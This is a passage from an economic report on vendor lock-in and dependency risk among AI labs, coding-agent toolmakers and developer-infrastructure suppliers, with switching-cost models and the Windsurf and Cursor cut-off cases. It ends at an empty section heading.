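# Vendor lock-in and dependency risk when AI companies build on other companies' developer tools

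## What AI companies build on, and what dependence means

Vendor lock-in occurs when a customer stays with a supplier because switching would cost more than the better alternative is worth. It is an old problem in the computer business, and AI companies now face it too, because their products do much of their work through software that other companies control. Much of that software is developer infrastructure, meaning the programs and services people use to write, build, test, store and run other software.

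Coding agents, which read, write, run and test code with little supervision, depend on developer infrastructure more than any other AI product. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub have adopted such agents, defines one as a large language model "running in a loop with tool access". Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the models, but most of the tools come from outside those labs.

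### One request, layer by layer

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a programmer who asks the company's coding agent to fix the failing tests in a project. The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model chooses the steps, but other software carries out each one.

The request goes first to the agent's own program, which engineers call the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt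 back, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. The labs write harnesses for their own models (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI). Independent companies such as Cursor and open-source projects such as OpenCode also write harnesses.

Customers can easily blame the model for changes caused by the harness. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text by which labs usually charge. The study covers only one harness and a small set of tasks, but it shows that a customer's bill can rise steeply even when the model stays the same. Qwen Code was itself built on another company's tool, Google's Gemini CLI, from which it was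 forked (copied and then developed independently).

The harness reaches the model through an application programming interface, or API, a fixed format for sending requests and receiving replies. The lab that runs the model controls the API and sets its prices and limits. The connection can be fairly open. Codex users can point the program at any service that follows the same format, which is why InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) calls it model-agnostic. The term fits the connection better than the program as a whole. According to Bolin, Codex ships with instructions written for particular models, and OpenAI's server supplies part of the prompt. When a conversation grows too long, the server condenses it and returns part of the result in an encrypted form that another company's model presumably can't use.

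To run the tests, the agent needs a language runtime, the program that executes code in a given language. Node.js does this for JavaScript. The user's project needs a runtime, and the harness may need one too. Claude Code, for instance, runs on Bun. Non-profit foundations look after Node.js and the standard version of Python, while start-ups wrote several of the newer runtimes.

If a test fails because a library of ready-made code is missing, the agent uses a package manager to download it from an online registry. The package manager and the registry can have different owners. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub owns npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and the Python Software Foundation runs the equivalent for Python.

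The programmer watches all this in an editor or a terminal. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is the dominant editor, used by 75.9% of respondents to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025). A terminal exposes the agent's maker to less risk, since every major operating system comes with one.

Finally, the repaired code goes to a code host, a service that stores a project with its history and lets colleagues review proposed changes. A test system there typically runs the tests again on a clean machine. GitHub, the biggest code host, also sells such a test service. Agents already use code hosts on a large scale. Ben Sghaier and colleagues cite a count of more than 456,000 changes proposed by five leading agents over six months.

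Microsoft is therefore involved in the editor, the JavaScript registry, the code host and the test service. It also sells a coding agent, GitHub Copilot, which competes with those of companies that use all four.

### Dependence in two directions

In this report, a dependency is an outside product or service without which a company's own product would stop working or get worse. Programmers use the word more narrowly, for a library that a program needs. A critical supplier is one whose failure or withdrawal would stop the customer's main product for longer than the customer could withstand. Most suppliers aren't critical. Losing its office chat service, for example, would inconvenience an AI company but wouldn't stop its main product.

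A platform owner controls a product that other companies build on, as Microsoft does with VS Code. A complement is a product that makes another more valuable when people use the two together. An extension that adds support for a programming language is a complement to an editor, and a good harness is a complement to a model. Vertical integration means bringing a supplier's or customer's activity inside the company by buying or building it. Marciniak (2026) observes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that integration can lower costs and make a product more coherent. But it can also make leaving harder for customers who have fitted their data, procedures and staff skills to one company's products.

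Labs and toolmakers depend on each other in different ways. A lab that relies on a toolmaker usually uses a cheap or free tool whose source code it can read and copy. The risk is that the tool will be neglected because the toolmaker runs out of money, loses interest or sells itself to a rival of the lab. A toolmaker that relies on a lab's model, as Cursor has done, pays by the token for an expensive service it cannot copy. The lab could raise the price, restrict access or launch a competing tool.

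Two companies are often both supplier and customer to each other. Microsoft, for example, hosts code for the AI labs and buys models from them for Copilot. Supply-chain researchers call the supplier's side "upstream" and the customer's side "downstream", but these terms lose their meaning when companies supply each other.

### Four questions for judging a dependency

Almost every software company has hundreds of dependencies, so a bare count says little. Four questions sort the serious ones from the rest:

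1. How much stops if the supplier fails or withdraws?
2. How long would a replacement take?
3. How many substitutes exist?
4. Does the supplier compete with the customer?

A company's dependence on a tool reflects both the damage that losing it would do and the time needed to replace it. A total stoppage that ends in an hour may do less harm than a slow decline lasting a year. Counting substitutes can overstate a company's options. Marciniak points out that several nominally separate models may rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, and the same is true of tools. Any supplier can fail by accident, but one that competes with its customer may also have a motive to disrupt service, because it could gain from the failure.

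Microsoft runs a marketplace of extensions for VS Code, which add functions such as a debugger to the editor. Several AI companies have built their own editors by forking VS Code. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX and software sovereignty in the era of AI-driven developer tools* explains that these forks cannot rely on Microsoft's marketplace, and James Governor, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, also describes Microsoft's position as a clear restriction. Cursor, Windsurf, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Antigravity instead use Open VSX, a registry that the non-profit Eclipse Foundation runs from Brussels.

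If Open VSX went down for a day, these editors would still open, their agents would still reach their models, and extensions already installed would mostly keep working. But new users could not add a debugger, and nobody could fetch updates, including security fixes. Amazon, Google and Cursor take this risk seriously enough that they were among the first customers of a paid service, which Loungou (2026) announced in April in *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry*. The service targets 99.95% availability, which allows more than four hours of downtime a year, and gives customers credits when it falls short.

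The registry's software is open source, so any of these companies could run a copy on its own machines, but filling it with extensions would be harder. Loungou counts over 12,000 extensions from more than 8,000 publishers. A newcomer would have to copy the extensions whose licences allow it and persuade the remaining publishers to join, one at a time. A programmer can choose between two large registries, but a company that makes a fork can use only one of them or host its own.

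Cursor can tolerate depending on Open VSX because the Eclipse Foundation, which runs it, is hardly a commercial rival, even though it hosts an open-source framework for building AI editors. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot competes directly with Cursor. In a survey by JetBrains (2026), which sells editors itself, 21% of developers used Copilot at work in May–July 2026 and 12% used Cursor. If Cursor relied on Microsoft's marketplace, it would need a direct competitor's permission to give its users a debugger.

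This dependency is real but fairly mild, and because several rivals share it, an outage gives none of them much of an edge. The more likely problem is strain from growing traffic. The registry served about 300 million downloads a month in April 2026, and Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX 1.0.0* later put the figure above 600 million. Loungou attributes part of the growing load to agents, which let one developer generate as much traffic as dozens did before. The foundation sells a paid service, so its claims about its own importance deserve some skepticism, but the list of customers supports the main point.

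### What a map of the supply chain can show

Judging one layer this way takes a page or two. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues instead try to chart the whole industry from public documents.

Their procedure starts from 36 developers of large models. For each developer and each month since November 2022, a program runs Google searches for words such as "partnership", "acquisition" and "licensing", then downloads the pages it finds, more than 13,000 so far. A language model reads every page twice and lists each pair of organisations the page connects, with a one-sentence description and a supporting quotation. A further step labels the relationship. "Provision" means that one organisation supplies another with goods, services or access. "One-sided dependency" means that one organisation builds on, forks or embeds another's product without the other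 deliberately supplying it. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen entries by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, found one error, and could not check the other four, mostly because pages had vanished or changed.

The map contains about 9,700 organisations. After dropping those that appear fewer than three times, Cen and colleagues analyse 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The organisations include governments and universities as well as companies, and a relationship that the press reports in several months counts once for each month.

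The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, borrowed from competition economics, measures concentration among companies. If company *i* has a share *s*ᵢ of all links, the index is H = Σ*s*ᵢ². It equals 1 when one company has all the links and 1/*N* when *N* companies have equal shares, so 1/H is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same H.

| Links between companies | Companies | Share of the top 10% | H | 1/H |
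|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Provision | 1,705 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |

Concentration is highest in computing hardware, followed by models. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links overall, partly because of the method. Cen and colleagues started their search from 36 named developers, and they warn that this biases the rankings toward those developers. The shares are also based on the number of reported links rather than revenue, which the researchers expect would probably show higher concentration.

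They also conclude that concentration is rising, but the evidence for this is less clear. The share of the top 10% has risen gradually since the end of 2023, but so has 1/H, which on its own indicates a more even spread. Both can rise when many small newcomers join a growing network, so whether concentration is rising depends on the measure used.

The larger difficulty for developer infrastructure is that some dependencies never reach the public record. The study has a tag for developer tools but gives no concentration figures for them. Press coverage follows deals, and a company that downloads a free runtime signs no deal and issues no press release. The "one-sided dependency" label could capture such a link, but only if the searches find a page that mentions it. About 80% of the links in the analysis rest on a single document in their month, so whether the study records a relationship at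 all can depend on one reporter's interest. The searches also run in English and miss pages behind paywalls.

Private contracts are also unavailable, so the data doesn't include the prices, notice periods and cancellation rights that determine how exposed a customer is. An entry can record that one company supplies another with a model, but only the history of particular companies can show how much would stop without that model, and for how long.

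## How switching costs create lock-in

A switching cost is everything a customer must spend or lose to move from one supplier to another. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to investments that a customer makes in its current supplier and would have to repeat for a new one. The investment can be staff time rather than a payment to the supplier. A company that spends a month fitting its product to one lab's model has invested a month of salaries and would have to spend something similar to fit it to another lab's model.

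### When a customer stays

Let *S* be the switching cost and *G* the amount a customer would gain each year by moving, for *T* years. Gains in later years count for less, because money in hand today could earn a return *r* in the meantime. The customer stays when

*S* > *G*/(1 + *r*) + *G*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *G*/(1 + *r*)ᵀ

Suppose a better supplier would save a company $200,000 a year for three years, and the discount rate, *r*, is 10%. The three savings are worth about $182,000, $165,000 and $150,000 today, or $497,000 in total. If moving costs $600,000, the company stays with its current supplier, even though it knows the other one is better.

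The same calculation shows how large a premium the current supplier can charge because of lock-in. A premium of about $241,000 a year for three years has a present value of $600,000. The company already gives up $200,000 a year by staying, so the supplier could raise its price by roughly another $41,000 a year before the company left.

The answer depends heavily on how long the gain lasts. If the current supplier will catch up within a year, moving is worth only $182,000, and a much smaller switching cost is enough to keep the customer from leaving. Rapid progress in AI therefore has opposite effects on lock-in, because it produces better alternatives more often but shortens how long each one stays better.

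A rival can also pay part of the switching cost. In the example, just over $103,000 would be enough to make the company move. Whether a rival will pay depends on how much it expects to earn from the customer. The lecture slides *Recognizing Lock-In* describe a case where changing internet providers costs the customer $50 and the new provider $25. A provider that expects to make $100 from the customer can cover the combined $75, but one that expects $70 cannot.

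### Bargains first, higher prices later

Suppliers know that customers will pay more once they are committed, so they compete to sign them up early. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out the simplest version of this competition. Two identical suppliers compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can promise its later price. Serving the customer costs *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and switching suppliers costs the customer *S*. In the second period the rival offers *c*₂, so the current supplier can charge almost *c*₂ + *S*. Both suppliers foresee this profit and bid for it, which drives the first price down to *c*₁ − *S*.

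If a service costs the supplier $1 million a year to provide and the switching cost *S* is $600,000, the customer pays $400,000 in the first year and $1.6 million in the second. The total is $2 million, which equals the supplier's cost over the two years. The customer is locked in during the second year, but the first-year discount has already offset the supplier's extra profit.

*Switching Costs* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) extends the idea to a relationship with no end date. Competing suppliers offer new customers a discount equal to *S* and recover it through a lasting markup of *S* × *r*/(1 + *r*). With the figures above, the discount is $600,000 and the markup is about $55,000 a year, far below $241,000 because the supplier collects it indefinitely instead of for three years.

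Introductory discounts often give customers only part of the profit that suppliers later make from locking them in. Farrell and Klemperer give several reasons. A very low introductory price attracts people who leave when it ends, so suppliers limit their discounts. Some suppliers spend the expected profit on advertising, which benefits customers little. Prices also cannot easily fall below zero, and much developer infrastructure is already free. The maker of a free runtime therefore has little room to compensate users in advance for what it might charge them later.

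Even if a vendor gives buyers back all its later lock-in profits through a low initial price, this pricing can distort their choices. Varian's *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* gives the example of a $150 printer whose replacement cartridges cost $50. People who print little benefit at the expense of people who print a lot. Klemperer adds that buyers may choose a better printer than they need and then use it too little.

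A supplier that must charge old and new customers the same price has to choose between exploiting its old customers and attracting new ones. A supplier with many committed customers tends to keep its price high, which leaves room for newcomers to win customers who have not yet chosen a supplier. Klemperer concludes that switching costs usually raise profits and harm buyers, although he concedes there is little convincing empirical evidence on profits.

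Unlike the theory's usual examples, the market for AI models is growing extremely fast. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells many labs' models, rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. With so much new business to win, a lab has good reason to keep its public prices attractive, though that reason will weaken as growth slows.

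A supplier can also exploit committed customers without raising prices, by letting quality slip or insisting on worse terms. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes this risk in AI supply chains. It sorts participants into six roles, from infrastructure providers to end users, and examines what each can do to stop harm, correct it, obtain compensation or prevent it. A customer with few alternatives may have to accept a contract in which the model provider disclaims responsibility. If the model then fails, the customer bears the legal and reputational damage and may have no other provider to switch to.

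### Where the cost comes from in AI development

Proprietary interfaces are the most visible source of switching costs. A program written for one lab's API may use functions that another lab lacks, such as the encrypted conversation summaries in OpenAI's Codex, or settings that another model does not support.

Stored data and history are hard to replace. Many AI applications search a company's documents by meaning. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent each piece of text. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so changing the embedding model means processing every document again. Code and its history are easy to copy from one code host to another, but discussions, review comments and access permissions are not.

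*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds session memory and cached prompts to the kinds of stored data that can lock in a customer. A provider keeps the processed form of a long prompt for a while and charges less when the customer sends it again. The more of this material a customer's workflow builds up with one provider, the more the customer loses by leaving. Caches usually last minutes or hours, so they matter most to an agent in the middle of a long job, and a company that plans its move can let them expire.

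A build configuration file specifies which software a test system installs, which tests it runs and where it sends the result. Each system has its own format. A company with hundreds of projects may have hundreds of these files, often written by people who have since left.

Staff develop shortcuts, troubleshooting knowledge and working routines around a tool. The cost of replacing these habits rarely appears in a budget, but it can exceed the price of the software. Varian cites a study of large business-management systems in which installation cost eleven times as much as the software, because of consultants, retraining and upgrades to other equipment.

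Developers tune prompts and agent programs to one model. They learn which wording it follows, how it misuses tools and when it stops too early, then write instructions to compensate. Hopkins and colleagues argue that applications built around a model's quirks can be costly to "transplant", and that moving them may require new evaluation, rebuilt workflows and retrained staff. They do not measure the cost.

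Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Lock 'em Up!*, observe that switching costs fall as equipment wears out but rise each year with stored information and training. Most switching costs in AI development are of the second kind. Low introductory prices can attract customers and also speed up this rise. In the theoretical model of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a low initial fee leads the customer to use a provider's AI model more, and the additional use produces learning specific to that provider, which raises the cost of leaving.

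Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer incurs once for each supplier, from transaction costs, which it incurs at every switch. A team that already knows two code editors can move between them without further learning, but a team that must reprocess its documents has to do so at every switch. Prompts fall between the two categories, because a company can keep a set for each of two models, but each set becomes outdated as the labs release new versions.

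### Nvidia's CUDA

Switching away from CUDA, the software layer for Nvidia's chips, involves most of these costs. Nvidia has offered CUDA since 2007 as a way to run general computations on graphics processors, and programs written in it run directly only on Nvidia hardware. It has since gained libraries of fast routines, debugging tools and a large workforce that knows how to use them. A rival chip must be cheap or fast enough to justify the cost of replacing all of this.

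Translating code written for Nvidia's CUDA is often easier than making it run fast on another company's chips. AMD, which makes competing chips, provides an interface called HIP that closely resembles CUDA, and a tool that converts much CUDA code automatically. But engineers write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic, to suit a particular chip. For example, Nvidia's chips process threads in groups of 32, and AMD's MI300 processes them in groups of 64. A kernel written for one may run correctly on the other but waste much of that chip's capacity.

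Even moving between generations of Nvidia's own chips can require retuning code. Shah and colleagues reported in *FlashAttention-3* (2024) that an earlier version of a widely used kernel reached only 35% of the maximum speed of Nvidia's H100, while their rewrite for that chip reached up to 75%. Automatically translating code for another company's chip would leave the same kind of tuning undone.

Most developers avoid writing kernels by using PyTorch, an open-source framework that supports chips from several makers and relies on specialists to write the kernels. Their switching cost is mainly the time needed to find operations that fail or run slowly on the new chip. Companies that write their own kernels also have to replace those kernels.

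The largest labs can afford to port their programs to other chips, because the cost of porting depends little on how many chips will run the program, while the savings grow with every chip. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD granted it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if certain targets were met. The grant works much like the introductory discount in the theory of switching costs, although some of the targets concern AMD's share price as well as OpenAI's purchases. A small company with the same porting problem doesn't have the bargaining power to get such a deal.

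### How often customers change models

Models appear much easier to replace than chips. An OpenRouter customer can switch by changing one string of text in a program, and sales figures show rapid turnover. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. They call a version "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth for capability when it appeared. Such a version typically lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks after its launch period, and after a year it had about 4% of its early share. Newer versions from other companies gained roughly four fifths of the lost share, or two thirds under a different definition of frontier.

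Zhang and colleagues followed individual applications and found that a frontier version's share fell within them, so existing customers were evidently sending more of their work to newer models. The fall in overall share does not by itself prove that old customers left. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start.

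AI labs are more durable than their individual models, since a lab can keep its position by replacing its models quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single model version loses 96% of its value in a year, while the capability a lab carries from one version to the next loses about 40% to 50%.

In other OpenRouter data, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that about 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active with it in the fifth month. Later groups left faster. The study, by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, attributes the difference to lock-in, in which the first model to solve a customer's problem becomes embedded in the customer's systems. Retention alone cannot establish lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay. Customers are locked in only when there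 is a better alternative that they would choose if switching were free.

Lock-in is probably not the main reason OpenRouter customers pay more for closed models, since the service is designed to make switching easy. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Yet Aubakirova and colleagues found that closed models still handled around 70% of OpenRouter's traffic in the year to November 2025. More likely, the intelligence scores miss something that buyers value, such as reliability over a long task.

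Few customers regularly use a second model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used several models in its latest month, and that the median application sent all its tokens to one model. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, had described using several models as common among applications there. Demirer and colleagues, who also had data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that more firms were using several models over time but that most still concentrated on one. They take this as a sign of experimentation.

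Switching is also likely to be more common on OpenRouter than elsewhere, because its customers chose a reseller partly to keep their options open and don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. Zhang and colleagues expect businesses that have thoroughly tested a model within their own systems to switch more slowly.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved a project off a model or service that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had withdrawn, and analysed 3,933 of them. Withdrawal is an unusually good test of lock-in because the customer must adapt to a new model even if it stays with the same supplier. Only the extra cost of choosing a rival's model over the supplier's own successor still holds it there.

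Even so, only 8% of the projects that named their new model switched to a different provider. Another 16% added a second provider and kept the first. Projects that reported a breakdown were no more likely to switch providers than the others. The sample consists of public code. Two people checked 300 of the matched changes and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations, but the 8% figure also held among those.

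Kim's result and the OpenRouter figures describe different customers. In 94% of the migrations Kim studied, developers had to edit source code, usually because they had written the model's name directly into it. When the model disappeared, the quickest fix was to substitute its successor's name. Many of these developers may never have compared the alternatives, which would make inertia as good an explanation as lock-in.

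### Common interfaces and tuned agents

Some people expect switching models to stay easy because a customer can try a new model in minutes if several labs accept the same request format. Others expect it to get harder as customers use agents, which depend on a model's behaviour over dozens of steps as well as the format of its replies. Kim's figures give some support to both views.

| Type of application | Changes studied | Median files changed | Median lines added |
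|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Document search | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Switching vendors takes about ten times as much new code for an agent as for an application that only sends prompts. It takes over a hundred times as much for a fine-tuned model, which a developer has trained further on its own examples, because the extra training does not transfer to the replacement. In the smaller set of changes that people checked by hand, the three types that need more code took between 224 and 411 lines.

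Even 693 lines is a modest amount of programming, and coding agents are making such work cheaper. An AI assistant was listed as co-author on 43% of the changes. If the whole move costs $5,000, then by the three-year calculation the supplier can charge a premium of only about $2,000 a year. On this evidence, the need to rewrite code is no longer enough to lock in most of a model's customers.

Line counts leave out the work of checking that the new model performs as well as the old one. Kim cites earlier research in which prompts became much less accurate when developers moved them unchanged to another model, and another study in which a good average score hid failures on particular tasks. The problem is worse for agents, since a change in behavior early in a job can affect everything after it. For a bank or a hospital, repeating the tests and approvals could easily cost more than the programming.

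Sales data from OpenRouter do not show that agents make customers slower to switch models. Programming is the main use on OpenRouter, and coding agents are among its largest applications, yet a frontier version's share of programming traffic halves in nine weeks. The same drop takes seven months in role-play, and Zhang and colleagues found no decline in translation. If tuning an agent to one model made switching much harder, programming should be among the slowest uses to change. Switching is probably easier because many of the coding agents on OpenRouter work with models from several labs, and a programmer can quickly see whether a new model's code passes the tests.

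Lock-in is therefore likely to be strongest where an agent is built around one model and success is hard to check. A software layer that translates between providers solves only the interface part of the problem. Kim concludes that projects that already have such a layer need smaller repairs, but his medians do not show this. Projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines, while those without one added 8, perhaps because larger applications are more likely to have a layer.

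A company can estimate its own switching cost by running its usual tasks on a rival's model and counting what fails. Few developers in Kim's sample seem to have been ready to do this, since only 4.5% of the messages describing their changes mention a set of tests for the model's performance.

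## When a supplier withdraws its product

A customer that chooses to leave a supplier can pick the moment and spread the work of switching over months, but if the supplier withdraws its product, the customer has to switch on the supplier's timetable. Suppliers rarely turn away paying customers, but one that also competes with its customer may have a motive to. Economists call it foreclosure when a company denies a rival an input or a route to customers, or offers either on worse terms.

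### When cutting off a customer pays

Suppose a lab sells its model to a toolmaker and also sells a coding agent of its own. It earns a margin *m* on each unit of usage sold through the toolmaker. On each unit sold through its own agent it earns *M*, which is often larger because no toolmaker takes a share of the price. If the lab cuts the toolmaker off, it loses *m* on every unit, but a share *d* of that usage moves to its own agent and earns *M*. The cut-off pays when

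*d* × *M* > *m*, or *d* > *m*/*M*

With *m* = $2 and *M* = $8, the threshold is 25%. The lab gives up $200 on 100 units. If 30 of those units move to its own agent, it earns $240 there and gains $40 overall, but if only 20 move, it earns $160 and loses $40. Competition authorities use a version of this calculation, called vertical arithmetic, to judge whether a company that buys a supplier would then have reason to stop supplying its rivals.

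The customer's size does not affect the result of the test, because it scales the loss and the gain equally. The ratio of the margins matters much more. A lab that sells its own agent cheaply to attract users may earn less on it than on sales through the toolmaker. In that case, cutting off the toolmaker loses the lab money even if every user switches to the lab's agent.

The share *d* depends on users' alternatives. They chose the toolmaker's product as well as the lab's model, and many will keep the tool after a cut-off and give up the model. Suppose that 40 of the 100 units would move to the lab's agent if the tool offered no other good model. The lab would then gain $120. If the tool already offers a rival lab's model, perhaps only 10 units would move, and the lab would lose $120.

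Programmers change models quickly when they have a reason. The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* gives the example of Rippling, a maker of personnel software with hundreds of engineers. Anthropic's models did 57% of the engineers' coding work and OpenAI's did 16%. Within months, the two labs had swapped places as OpenAI undercut Anthropic on price.

Users who abandon the tool don't all switch to the lab's own product. In *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, Constantin (2026) reported that Cursor's higher prices led some companies to switch to Anthropic's agent and others to choose open-source harnesses that cut their bills by as much as 97%. Those companies left because of price, but users who lose access to a model have the same alternatives.

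A third possibility is for users to bring their own API keys. A key is a code that identifies a customer to the lab, which then bills that customer directly. Someone who enters a key in the toolmaker's settings keeps both the tool and the model, and the lab still earns roughly *m*. If a share *k* of the usage continues this way, the cut-off pays when

*d* × *M* + *k* × *m* > *m*, or *d* > (1 − *k*) × *m*/*M*

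Own keys lower *d*, but they also lower the threshold, so the result depends on who uses them. If 30 of 100 units would otherwise move to the lab's agent and a random fifth of all usage switches to own keys, 24 units still move, the threshold falls to 20%, and the cut-off is still profitable. But the users who set up a key are probably those most attached to the lab's model, and many of them would otherwise have moved to its agent. If all 20 units that switch to own keys come from the 30 likely movers, only 10 move. The lab then earns $80 from its agent and $40 from the keys, which is $80 less than it earned before the cut-off.

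The simple test leaves out some effects. Other toolmakers may see the cut-off and shift their work to a more dependable lab. But the lab may also value slowing a competitor or keeping information from it. If *b* is the net value of these effects per unit, the threshold becomes (*m* − *b*)/*M*.

The test also assumes that the lab has enough computing capacity for all its customers. A lab that is short of capacity can sell the toolmaker's allocation to another customer at a similar margin. Cutting off the toolmaker then costs the lab almost nothing, so even a small *d* makes it profitable.

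### Windsurf in 2025

Windsurf made a code editor with a built-in agent and let users choose among several labs' models. In the spring of 2025, the press reported that OpenAI planned to buy the company for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet capacity it sold directly to Windsurf.

Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to the *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025), which Windsurf issued before Cognition acquired it. It could buy some Claude capacity from other companies that run the models, but not enough to meet demand in that time. It therefore removed direct access to Claude for users on its free plan or a trial of its paid plan, and told them to use their own API keys. It warned paying users of possible short-term shortages. It also cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw demand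 away from Claude.

Free and trial users lost the most. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* described creating a key and adding it by hand as a big barrier, and suggested developers might now be less likely to choose Windsurf. A toolmaker depends on its free plan to find future customers, so a restriction that spares most paying users can still reduce later sales.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), he said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic preferred lasting partnerships. He also said the company was short of computing capacity.

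These two reasons fit together, because a lab that cannot serve all its customers has to turn somebody away, and it gives up little by choosing the one its main competitor is about to own. Price does not seem to have been the problem, since Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity throughout. Anthropic could also earn a margin on Windsurf users who switched to Claude Code or to Cursor, which still bought Claude.

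OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, which Anthropic had been reacting to, fell through in July 2025, reportedly because of a disagreement with Microsoft over rights to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its researchers, and paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology. Days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company, including the product, the brand and most of the staff.

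On July 16, two days after Cognition announced its purchase of Windsurf, Windsurf updated its statement to say that all paid users now had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Previously, they had needed their own API keys to use this newer model. The timing suggests that the prospect of OpenAI's ownership mattered more to Anthropic than the shortage of capacity. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic was adding capacity from Amazon at the time, and free users still had to bring their own keys.

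### Cursor in 2026

Cursor faced a similar threat a year later, but with much more warning. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy the company for $60 billion in stock (Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*). SpaceX had absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, in February, so Cursor would share an owner with the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In July, before the purchase closed, Cursor added Grok 4.5 to every plan.

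SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on August 14. On August 28, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract with Cursor under a change-of-control clause, which lets one side cancel when the other gets a new owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a shutoff date of November 12, giving 76 days' notice, which it described as the longest the contract provided for. Cursor would keep access to existing models until then but would not receive new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

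Musk replied that he "couldn't care less". Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI. Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown announced that Anthropic would increase the computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, as Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

OpenAI extended the November 12 shutoff deadline, and on December 2 the companies announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the product would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement strengthened protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models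 in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for roughly 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He had a clear interest in reassuring customers, and Forkast objected that the figure obscures the disruption to developers who rely on those models in their daily work. The figure can also understate Cursor's potential losses, because a developer who sends a tenth of their requests to an OpenAI model and leaves Cursor because that model is gone takes the rest of their requests too. It also covers only OpenAI's older models, while the notice also deprived Cursor of a stronger model that its users had not yet tried.

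It is harder to infer *d* from the 5% figure. If 95% of the traffic already ran on other models, Cursor's users evidently had substitutes they liked, and most of those affected could have switched without leaving the editor. But the people who still chose OpenAI's models over Claude and Grok may have had an unusually strong preference, and so been more willing to move to Codex.

### Why OpenAI gave notice

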